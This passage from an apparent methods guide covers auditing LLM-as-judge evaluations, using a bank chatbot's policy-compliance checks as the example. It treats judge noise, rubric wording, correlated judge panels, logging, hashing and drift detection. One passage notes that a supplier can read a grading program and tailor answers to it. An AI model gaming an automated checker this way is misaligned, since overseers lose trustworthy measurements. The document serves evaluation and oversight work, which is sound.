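On two of the four collections, calibration accounts for more than half of the gain. Letting the judge reinterpret the rubric each time, instead of locking it, lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.07, not much more than the standard errors. RULERS' agreement with people stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reversed or paraphrased the source rubric, but individual scores could have changed without affecting that measure.

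Locking the specification makes an evaluation repeatable because it leaves nothing to reword, but it does not establish that the locked version is the right one. Hong and colleagues generated the specification three times from the same rubric and got different results, any of which they could have locked. For summaries, the number of checklist items that required a sentence-level quote averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. They also concede that a vague rubric may stay vague once locked.

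The same applies to the bank's five wordings. If the bank locks wording A, every auditor will find a failure rate close to 3.8%, and if it locks wording E, close to 6.4%. Both results would be reproducible, but the chatbot would meet the limit only under wording A. Only expert labels or a decision about the policy can settle which result is right.

### Replacing the judge with a program

A program gives the same verdict on the same text every time. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had three language models translate rubrics into Python code, each in three versions with different software tools. They then tested how often each method preferred the better of two responses.

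| Method | Medical answers | Arguments | General assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B with the written rubric | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of nine programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| Worst of nine programs | 40% | 67% | 58% |

The fastest programs ran about 192 times as fast as the Qwen judge, but on medical answers even the best did little better than chance. Picking the best of nine after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is. The code can also contain mistakes, such as a function that declared a maximum score of 20 although its parts added up to 19. An auditor can at least find such an error by reading the code, but a supplier can also read it and tailor its answers to the program.

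In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had a model write three programs per search topic to grade documents for relevance, then averaged the grades. Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and running them cost almost nothing. On three collections of short passages, the programs agreed with trained human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. They did worse than Sonnet on scientific articles about COVID-19, where their chance-corrected agreement with assessors was 0.51, compared with 0.68 for Sonnet.

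The programs' typical mistake was to miss relevant text that used unexpected words. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for phrases such as "thermal bridge" and gave the lowest grade to a passage that explained the idea without them. On two of the collections, the programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that assessors had given the highest. Adding 16 human-graded passages per topic cut that share to under 9%.

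Programs therefore stop verdicts from depending on the judge's instructions but can make them depend more on the wording of the judged text. When this happens, programs are a poor choice for an employer whose verdicts must not change with the style of a CV.

### Averaging over wordings and repeats

A majority vote over several runs reduces the influence of any one run, but it helps least when the judge's verdicts vary most. If the judge passes an answer 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while two majority votes of five runs each disagree only 1.7% of the time. If it passes the answer 60% of the time, voting reduces disagreement only from 48% to 43%. The bank pays for five times as many calls in both cases.

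Before combining verdicts by majority vote, the bank should also check why they differ. If verdicts change between repeats of one wording, the changes are noise, and a vote is a reasonable way to reduce it. But if three wordings consistently pass an answer and two consistently fail it, the wordings are setting different standards. If this happened with the answer "returns are never guaranteed", a majority vote would pass it every time, and the report would not show that the answer violates the policy under two fair readings.

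Averaging scores can produce a result that nobody defends. For one of the disputed Thai bar exam answers, the three examiners' marks average between 5 and 6 out of 10, which fits neither the strict nor the lenient reading of the grading rules. A team that averages should keep the separate votes and report how many records consistently get different verdicts under different wordings.

### Adding more judges

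Because models tend to share mistakes, a panel offers fewer independent opinions than it has members. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent votes is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging *n* judges' errors divides the variance by *n* if the errors are independent. If the errors have correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, a formula from survey sampling. The panel is then equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Nine judges therefore count as nine when their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one when the correlation is 1. Adding judges can never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/*r*.

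In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, used as judges. On 1,000 choices between two answers, the correlation was 0.44, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.0, effective votes. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people as the reference, the correlation was 0.39 and the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. Five judges already provided 90% of that.

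The panel was right on 72.0% of those sentence questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other three sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a bank would need expert labels to know which judge is best, and a panel at least protects it from choosing a bad one.

Rewording the prompt for all nine judges left the effective votes almost unchanged at 2.17, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered them to 1.94. Kohli did not test giving each judge a different wording. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, mixed models and prompts in 21 configurations and got about 2.6 effective votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added less independence than a new model family. The panel in *SynthAVE* did outperform every individual judge.

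Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. In Kohli's panel, the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The bank can calculate *r* from its own expert-labelled records by marking each judge right or wrong on each record and averaging the correlations over all pairs of judges. It should do this for each criterion, since agreement between judges can also depend on the task. Dalerci and colleagues found that chance-corrected agreement on factual correctness was 0.68 for answers to questions but 0.55 for summaries.

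### Sending uncertain cases to people

When a panel of judges disagrees, asking a person is better than adding another judge. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, but when they were split, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Sending every split case to a person would have covered about 250 of the panel's 280 errors and missed the 29 or so unanimous ones. It would also have required reading 681 of the 1,000 items, though Kohli had deliberately included many on which people disagree.

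*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) used a committee of programs and sent a case to an LLM judge when the programs' votes varied widely or their combined probability was close to 50%. An organisation could use the same signals to choose cases for people to review. It could also choose cases with checklist items that no quotation can support, which Hong and colleagues flag. Kohli also describes Trust or Escalate, which relies on a single model's confidence and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people.

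The bank might judge 10,000 stored answers once under each of five wordings, and decide in advance that a compliance officer will read:

- every answer on which the wordings disagree, say 1,000
- every answer that fails under all five, say 300, before the bank acts on it
- 200 answers drawn at random from the 8,700 that pass under all five
- any answer for which the judge returned no valid verdict or a quotation that is not in the text.

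At £10 per answer, reading the first three groups costs £15,000. Since a missed failure costs £500, reading the 1,000 disputed answers pays for itself if at least 20 of them break the policy. Only the random sample can reveal a mistake shared by all five wordings. If none of the 200 sampled answers breaks the policy, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the unanimous passes do, which is below the 2% break-even rate.

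As in the expert check, the officers should not see the judge's verdicts, and two of them should independently read part of the disputed group. An employer could similarly have a recruiter read every CV that passes under one wording but is rejected under another, plus a random sample of those rejected under every wording.

### Rewriting the rubric

If reviewers keep receiving the same kind of case, the rubric probably needs changing. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between five language models and human experts to find faulty questions in a 21-item checklist for research papers. One item asked whether a paper plotted the results "for each model". The language models tended to answer yes if there was at least one plot, while the experts required a plot for every statistical model.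 Average agreement on this item was about 10%, far lower than a coin toss would give, so the language models were consistently applying a different rule. Repeating the request or taking a vote would have confirmed their answer.

The researchers consulted eight experts and revised the checklist. They split a question about whether papers reported group sizes into two, one about the final statistical model and one about all those tested, and added examples to vague items. On the same set of papers, chance-corrected agreement among the five models and the human rater rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

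Some of that rise may not come from clearer wording. The researchers dropped four questions, including the one about plots, and dropping questions can raise agreement without making the remaining ones clearer. They also converted the old human answers to fit the new questions instead of collecting new answers. A bank can't drop a legal requirement because an LLM judge misreads it, but it can have people assess that criterion, as van der Kuil and colleagues suggest for ambiguous items.

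If certified wordings consistently give opposite verdicts on one type of answer, the policy itself probably needs rewriting, especially if experts also disagree about that type. The people responsible for the policy should make that decision, because an engineer who adjusts the prompt until "returns are never guaranteed" passes is deciding what the bank must tell its customers. The compliance department could settle this with one sentence: "Saying that returns are not guaranteed is not enough; the answer must say that the customer may get back less than they invested." The team would then add that sentence to all five wordings, test them again and rejudge last year's stored answers so that the two years stay comparable.

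## Recording the evaluation so that an auditor can repeat it

Suppose the bank reports that its chatbot breaks the policy in 4.2% of answers, and six months later an auditor gets 5.1%. The bank may have miscounted, the provider may have changed its servers, or the auditor may have worded the instructions differently. To find out which, the auditor needs files that the bank saved during the original run, because nobody can rerun a model that the provider has retired.

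### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

The easiest check is to recompute the result from the stored verdicts. This takes minutes, needs no access to the judge and should give exactly 4.2%. Any other figure means the bank miscounted or left records out. With the judge's raw replies, the auditor can also rerun the step that turns each reply into PASS or FAIL. But recomputing cannot show whether the judge would return the same verdicts again, or whether they were right.

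The auditor can also resend the stored requests, but this tests repeatability only for the service as it runs today. Some verdicts will change even if nothing is wrong, so the auditor needs the bank's repeat baseline for comparison. At a flip rate of 4.8%, resending 300 requests should change about 14 verdicts, and anything from roughly 7 to 22 would be unremarkable. Sixty changes would mean that something about the judge is different, but the auditor couldn't tell from the count what had changed.

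Finally, the auditor can run the evaluation again with newly written instructions or another judge. Only this check shows whether the conclusion depends on the bank's choices. It is also the hardest to interpret, since a different result does not show whether the bank or the auditor is right. The auditor should start with the recomputation, because an undetected counting error could otherwise look like a change in the judge.

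### What to keep for each request

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026), a study of judge upgrades, shows what can go wrong when researchers don't save raw replies. In the study, pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. When a weak judge debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round reply, and the researchers had saved only the verdicts, so they cannot tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from unreadable replies.

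The bank should keep the following, most of which Zhu and Zhang log for every request:

| Keep | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact request as sent, with the prompt, the judged text and all settings | The software may drop or alter a setting on the way |
| The raw reply | The auditor can read the verdict again and find refusals |
| The parsing rule, including what happens to ties, refusals and unreadable replies | A default verdict can change the failure rate |
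| The model name requested and the name returned | An undated name can start pointing to a newer model |
| The company that served the request | An intermediary may send the same model name to different hosts |
| The time before and after each call | The auditor can compare days and check that the prompt came first |
| The number of retries and the reason the reply ended | Repeated attempts and cut-off replies become visible |
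| A hash of every file | The auditor can detect later edits |

The first row refers to the bytes that left the bank's system, which may differ from the settings in its code. Zhu and Zhang's older logs contain only the settings, so the researchers cannot prove that their later replays matched the original requests exactly. The provider's documentation cannot replace a record of the bytes sent, because in one of their tests a model exceeded the documented limit on reply length 39-fold.

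Chen and colleagues called all their judge models through one intermediary, which could route calls for the same model to different hosts. They warn that fixing the model version but accepting the default routing does not fix the system that produces the judgments. They therefore chose the host themselves and logged which host answered each call.

A hash can prove that a file is unchanged since someone computed the hash, but a bank that holds both could replace both. The bank should therefore give the list of hashes to the auditor or another outside party on the day of the run. Hashes also cannot reveal a run that the bank left out, so the bank needs a register of excluded runs with the reason for each. Zhu and Zhang's register has eleven entries. In one, two copies of their program wrote to the same folder and sent 285 requests instead of the planned 100, leaving 21 items with conflicting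 results. The researchers discarded all of that day's runs and repeated them, which removed any temptation to pick the more convenient result for each item.

### Keeping earlier files unchanged

Yuchen Zhu's 2026 ICLR paper, *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, describes a one-way audit chain that runs from the prompts to the raw outputs, each judge's assessments, the processed records and the summary tables. Each step reads the previous step's files and writes new ones, and nobody edits the earlier ones. If the bank finds an error in its parsing rule, it corrects the rule and saves a second set of verdicts beside the first. An auditor can then trace the failure rate back to individual replies and see what the correction changed.

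The chain also keeps results from different judge prompts apart. In Yuchen Zhu's most extreme example, the same eight stored outputs scored an average of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 under three versions of the judge's prompt. The judge marked all eight as breaking the required format under the first version, and none under the other two. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but the example is a good reason to follow the paper's rule against pooling results across judge versions. If the bank changed its judge prompt in July and averaged the whole year's verdicts, the resulting failure rate would not be accurate for either prompt.

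### How precisely the record identifies the judge

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report one of three levels of snapshot identity:

| Level | What the record identifies | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name | How the service behaved during that run |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has fixed | The weights were the same, but verdicts may still vary |
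| L2 | A hash of the weights on the evaluator's own server, plus the software, hardware and batch-invariant settings | Replies repeat much more closely on a quiet server, if the evaluator has tested this |

The bank's dated snapshot probably puts it at L1, and the researchers note that careful teams tend to believe they are safe at that level. But the boundary with L0 is unclear, since Zhu and Zhang class their own main runs as L0 even though the judge's name included a date. So the bank should also save what the provider promised about the name at the time. A higher level makes the judge easier to identify but does not make it more accurate.

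The level is the first item on Zhu and Zhang's 24-item reporting checklist. The other items cover the following:

- the model names returned, and how the provider really handled each important setting
- pilot measurements of the judge's noise and of how far apart the judged items are
- how often a sound judge and a faulty one would pass each criterion, and when the team fixed it
- whether the result uses single replies or a combination, and how it treats invalid ones
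- the request log, the cap on requests, and technical success reported separately from the result
- excluded runs, access to the files, and costs.

An evaluator who cannot fill in an item writes "unmeasured". According to the researchers, eight of the items need only logging and seven need a pilot.

The checklist has no item for rewording. The Judge Card, a template from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, covers this with the excess flip rate for each type of rewrite and the response to a stricter or more lenient policy. It also lists the judge's snapshot, the audit date, the policy, the sampled items, the parsing and retry rule, and the number of unreadable replies. (The bank can leave out the composite score, given its problems.)

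The audit date matters because a card can go out of date. When the researchers later repeated their measurements, Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate on identical requests had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's had risen from 0.7% to 2.3%. They suggest that the providers may have changed the models in between. Neither template has a field for agreement with experts, so the bank should add its counts of wrong passes and wrong fails.

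*Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the conference should require a similar record with results that depend on hosted models. The record would include a few automatic checks, such as whether the model still refuses the same requests.

### Confidential records and secret prompts

The bank cannot publish its customers' conversations, and it may want to keep the judge's prompt secret. Zhu and Zhang faced a similar problem with the providers' raw replies, so they put the replies in a restricted set of files and published a hash of each file. An auditor who later gains access can use the hashes to confirm that the files are the originals.

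Evaluators can also publish identifiers instead of texts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 judges of student essays, including essays from a collection whose rules forbid redistribution. The published files list the scores by official essay number and include a script that checks whether a reader's copy of the essays matches the one used in the study. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, also published identifiers and verdicts without the texts. They released every verdict partly because the providers may retire the judges.

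Identifiers are enough only if the auditor can get the texts elsewhere. Nobody outside the bank has its customers' conversations, so the auditor would have to read them on the bank's systems. Removing names just before the audit would change the judge's input, and possibly some verdicts. Removing the names before the first run is better, because the original and the repeat then use the same text.

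A hash of a short text can also leak information, because someone can guess the text, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. To prevent this, the bank can add a long random string to each text before hashing it and keep the string secret. The bank can do the same with the prompt and publish the hash on the day of the run. Anyone who later receives the prompt and the string can then confirm that the prompt is the original.

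### Fixing the criterion before the run

A dated criterion proves that the bank did not choose its limit after seeing the result, but not that the limit made sense. Zhu and Zhang had required a level of agreement that none of the commercial providers they later tested came close to. They now recommend that the team run a small pilot to measure the judge's noise, simulate how often judges would pass the criterion, and freeze it only if a sound judge would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%.

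For example, the bank might require that at most 10 of 1,000 verdicts (1%) change when an auditor resends the requests. Its pilot finds flip rates of 2%, 3% and 4.8% for the three judges it could use. If verdicts flip independently, the chances of passing are:

| Judge's flip rate | Expected changes | Chance of 10 or fewer | Chance of 30 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no such judge available) | 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
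| 2% | 20 | 1% | 99% |
| 3% | 30 | under 0.01% | 55% |
| 4.8% | 48 | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

Even the best available judge would almost certainly fail the 1% criterion, so the test could not distinguish it from a bad judge. A limit of 30 changes would separate the 2% judge from the 4.8% judge. But the bank may adopt that limit only if the verdicts would still be fit for its purpose with 3% of them changing. Otherwise, it has to keep the stricter limit and produce the verdict differently, for example by combining several replies.

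A pilot can be cheap. The one that exposed Zhu and Zhang's unreachable criterion cost about 3 yuan, less than half a US dollar.

The bank should also freeze everything else that could change the result. Han and Kim hashed their prompt, parsing rule, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before collecting the main results. The bank should freeze the measure as well, because Zhu and Zhang's replays looked far more consistent when compared pair by pair than as full rankings.

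A good record shows when and why the evaluation plan changed. After seeing results from three judges, Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge because they did not want to open another hosting account. They also changed how majority votes treat ties. Their deviation record includes both decisions, so readers can assess whether either one affected the findings.

### Replacing a retired judge

Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during Sunkavalli's study, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones. Every judge rescored the same 12 essays at fixed times, which revealed the loss immediately, but there was no way to collect the missing scores. All five version changes in the study also made the judge stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched judges between two years could have mistaken the new judge's strictness for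 a decline in its students' writing.

A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on human-labelled judgments. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a clear difference after correction for multiple testing. Both were between the two smallest Qwen models, and on one dataset accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before. Small improvements could have gone undetected, but these results do not justify the bank skipping validation on the assumption that a new version is better.

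A newer judge is not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma became stricter on a constructed test set, but the effect was much smaller and uncertain on ordinary proposals. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Its written reasons remained specific to each proposal, so someone who read only those might not have noticed the change.

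Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before a switch, and a different response to each kind of change:

| What changed | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Scores shift, but items keep their order | Correct for the difference |
| The order of items | Items swap places more often than in repeat runs | Score everything again |
| The ability to tell items apart | Most items get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

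They set the thresholds for this test after seeing some of their data, although the test gave fitting diagnoses for two later pairs of models. Correcting for strictness can fix an average, but in their study it removed less than 8% of the differences on individual proposals. It could therefore help with the bank's yearly failure rate, but not with an employer's shortlist.

When a provider announces a retirement date, the bank can proceed as follows:

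1. It selects about 200 stored answers with expert labels, including clear passes, clear failures, borderline cases and a random group.
2. It runs both judges several times on these answers with the same prompt, and subtracts each judge's own noise from the difference between them.
3. It compares the new judge's wrong passes and wrong fails with the limits it set for the old one.
4. It repeats the rewording and adversarial tests, because the old results do not carry over.
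5. It has the new judge score last year's answers before comparing the two years.

If the old judge becomes unavailable without notice, the bank can still compare the new judge with the stored verdicts, provided it kept several runs. It should also publish the judge's version with every result. *ROSE* (2026), which presents a judge for database queries, includes the model and its release month in the judge's name. A new model replaces the old one only if it does better against expert labels on all four chosen measures, and earlier scores keep the old judge's name.

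To detect unannounced changes in the judge, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. A worse chatbot cannot affect those answers, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score is a poor way to detect this, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, doing so raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

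Li's alternative works like a bet. Let *g* be the gap between the judge's score and the human label on one answer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *q* be its average at the start. The stake begins at 1, and each new score multiplies it by:

1 + λ(g − q)

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier scores. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. With one bet on higher scores and another on lower scores, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the bank checks. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. Smaller changes take more answers to detect. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

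### Checking the result with another provider's judge

An auditor without expert labels may try a judge from another company. Han and Kim's November 2026 study tested how much that proves. Five judges assessed 4,000 pairs of answers from nine AI systems, and the study compared the resulting rankings with one based on people's votes on the same answers. The last column shows how often each judge's clear preferences matched people's on the 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference.

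| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Items with the same verdict in three runs | Clear preferences that matched people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 100% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 94.2% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 86.8% | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 84.5% | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 80.7% | 7 of 14 |

Nine systems form 36 pairs. A correlation of 0.889 means that the judge and the voters ordered two of those pairs differently, while 0.167 means that they ordered 15 differently. Luna's repeat agreement of about 81% was a poor indicator of how far its ranking would differ from the voters'.

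Accepting a conclusion only when Luna agreed with Haiku or Flash-Lite removed most of Luna's mismatches with the voters. Seven of the eight shared conclusions matched the voters, but the other 15 pairs were left without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one pair where both differed from the voters. A second judge can therefore expose a problem, but agreement between judges does not prove that the result is correct.

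The votes measure what users liked rather than what was correct, so Haiku's better match with voters does not show that it is more accurate than Opus. For the same reason, and because Luna ran with reasoning switched off, the study does not show that Luna is a bad judge in general. An auditor of the bank's policy would learn more from a few hundred expert labels than from a third judge.

### Signs that should make an auditor suspicious

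None of the following proves misconduct, but each is a reason to ask for more files or run another test. Some suggest that the evaluation was never repeatable, or that nobody checked:

- The bank has verdicts but no raw replies, or thousands of replies without one refusal, retry or unreadable answer.
- The log contains an undated model name, or omits the name that the provider returned.
- The report offers successful requests and matching hashes as evidence of repeatability, but no flip rate.
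- Repeat agreement is exactly 100% even on borderline answers, which may mean that a cache returned stored replies.

Others suggest that someone chose the wording, the limit or the data after seeing results:

- The prompt file is newer than the first reply, or its name ends in "v7" and nobody can produce the results from the earlier versions.
- The provider's invoice covers far more calls than the log.
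- The limit is just above the reported figure, and no dated document from before the run contains it.
- The plan names one measure and the report uses another.
- Nearly all the excluded records or runs would have made the result worse.
- The bank's wording is more lenient than every alternative. If the auditor obtains 19 equivalent wordings and all of them give a higher failure rate than the bank's, an arbitrary choice of wording would have produced that only one time in 20.
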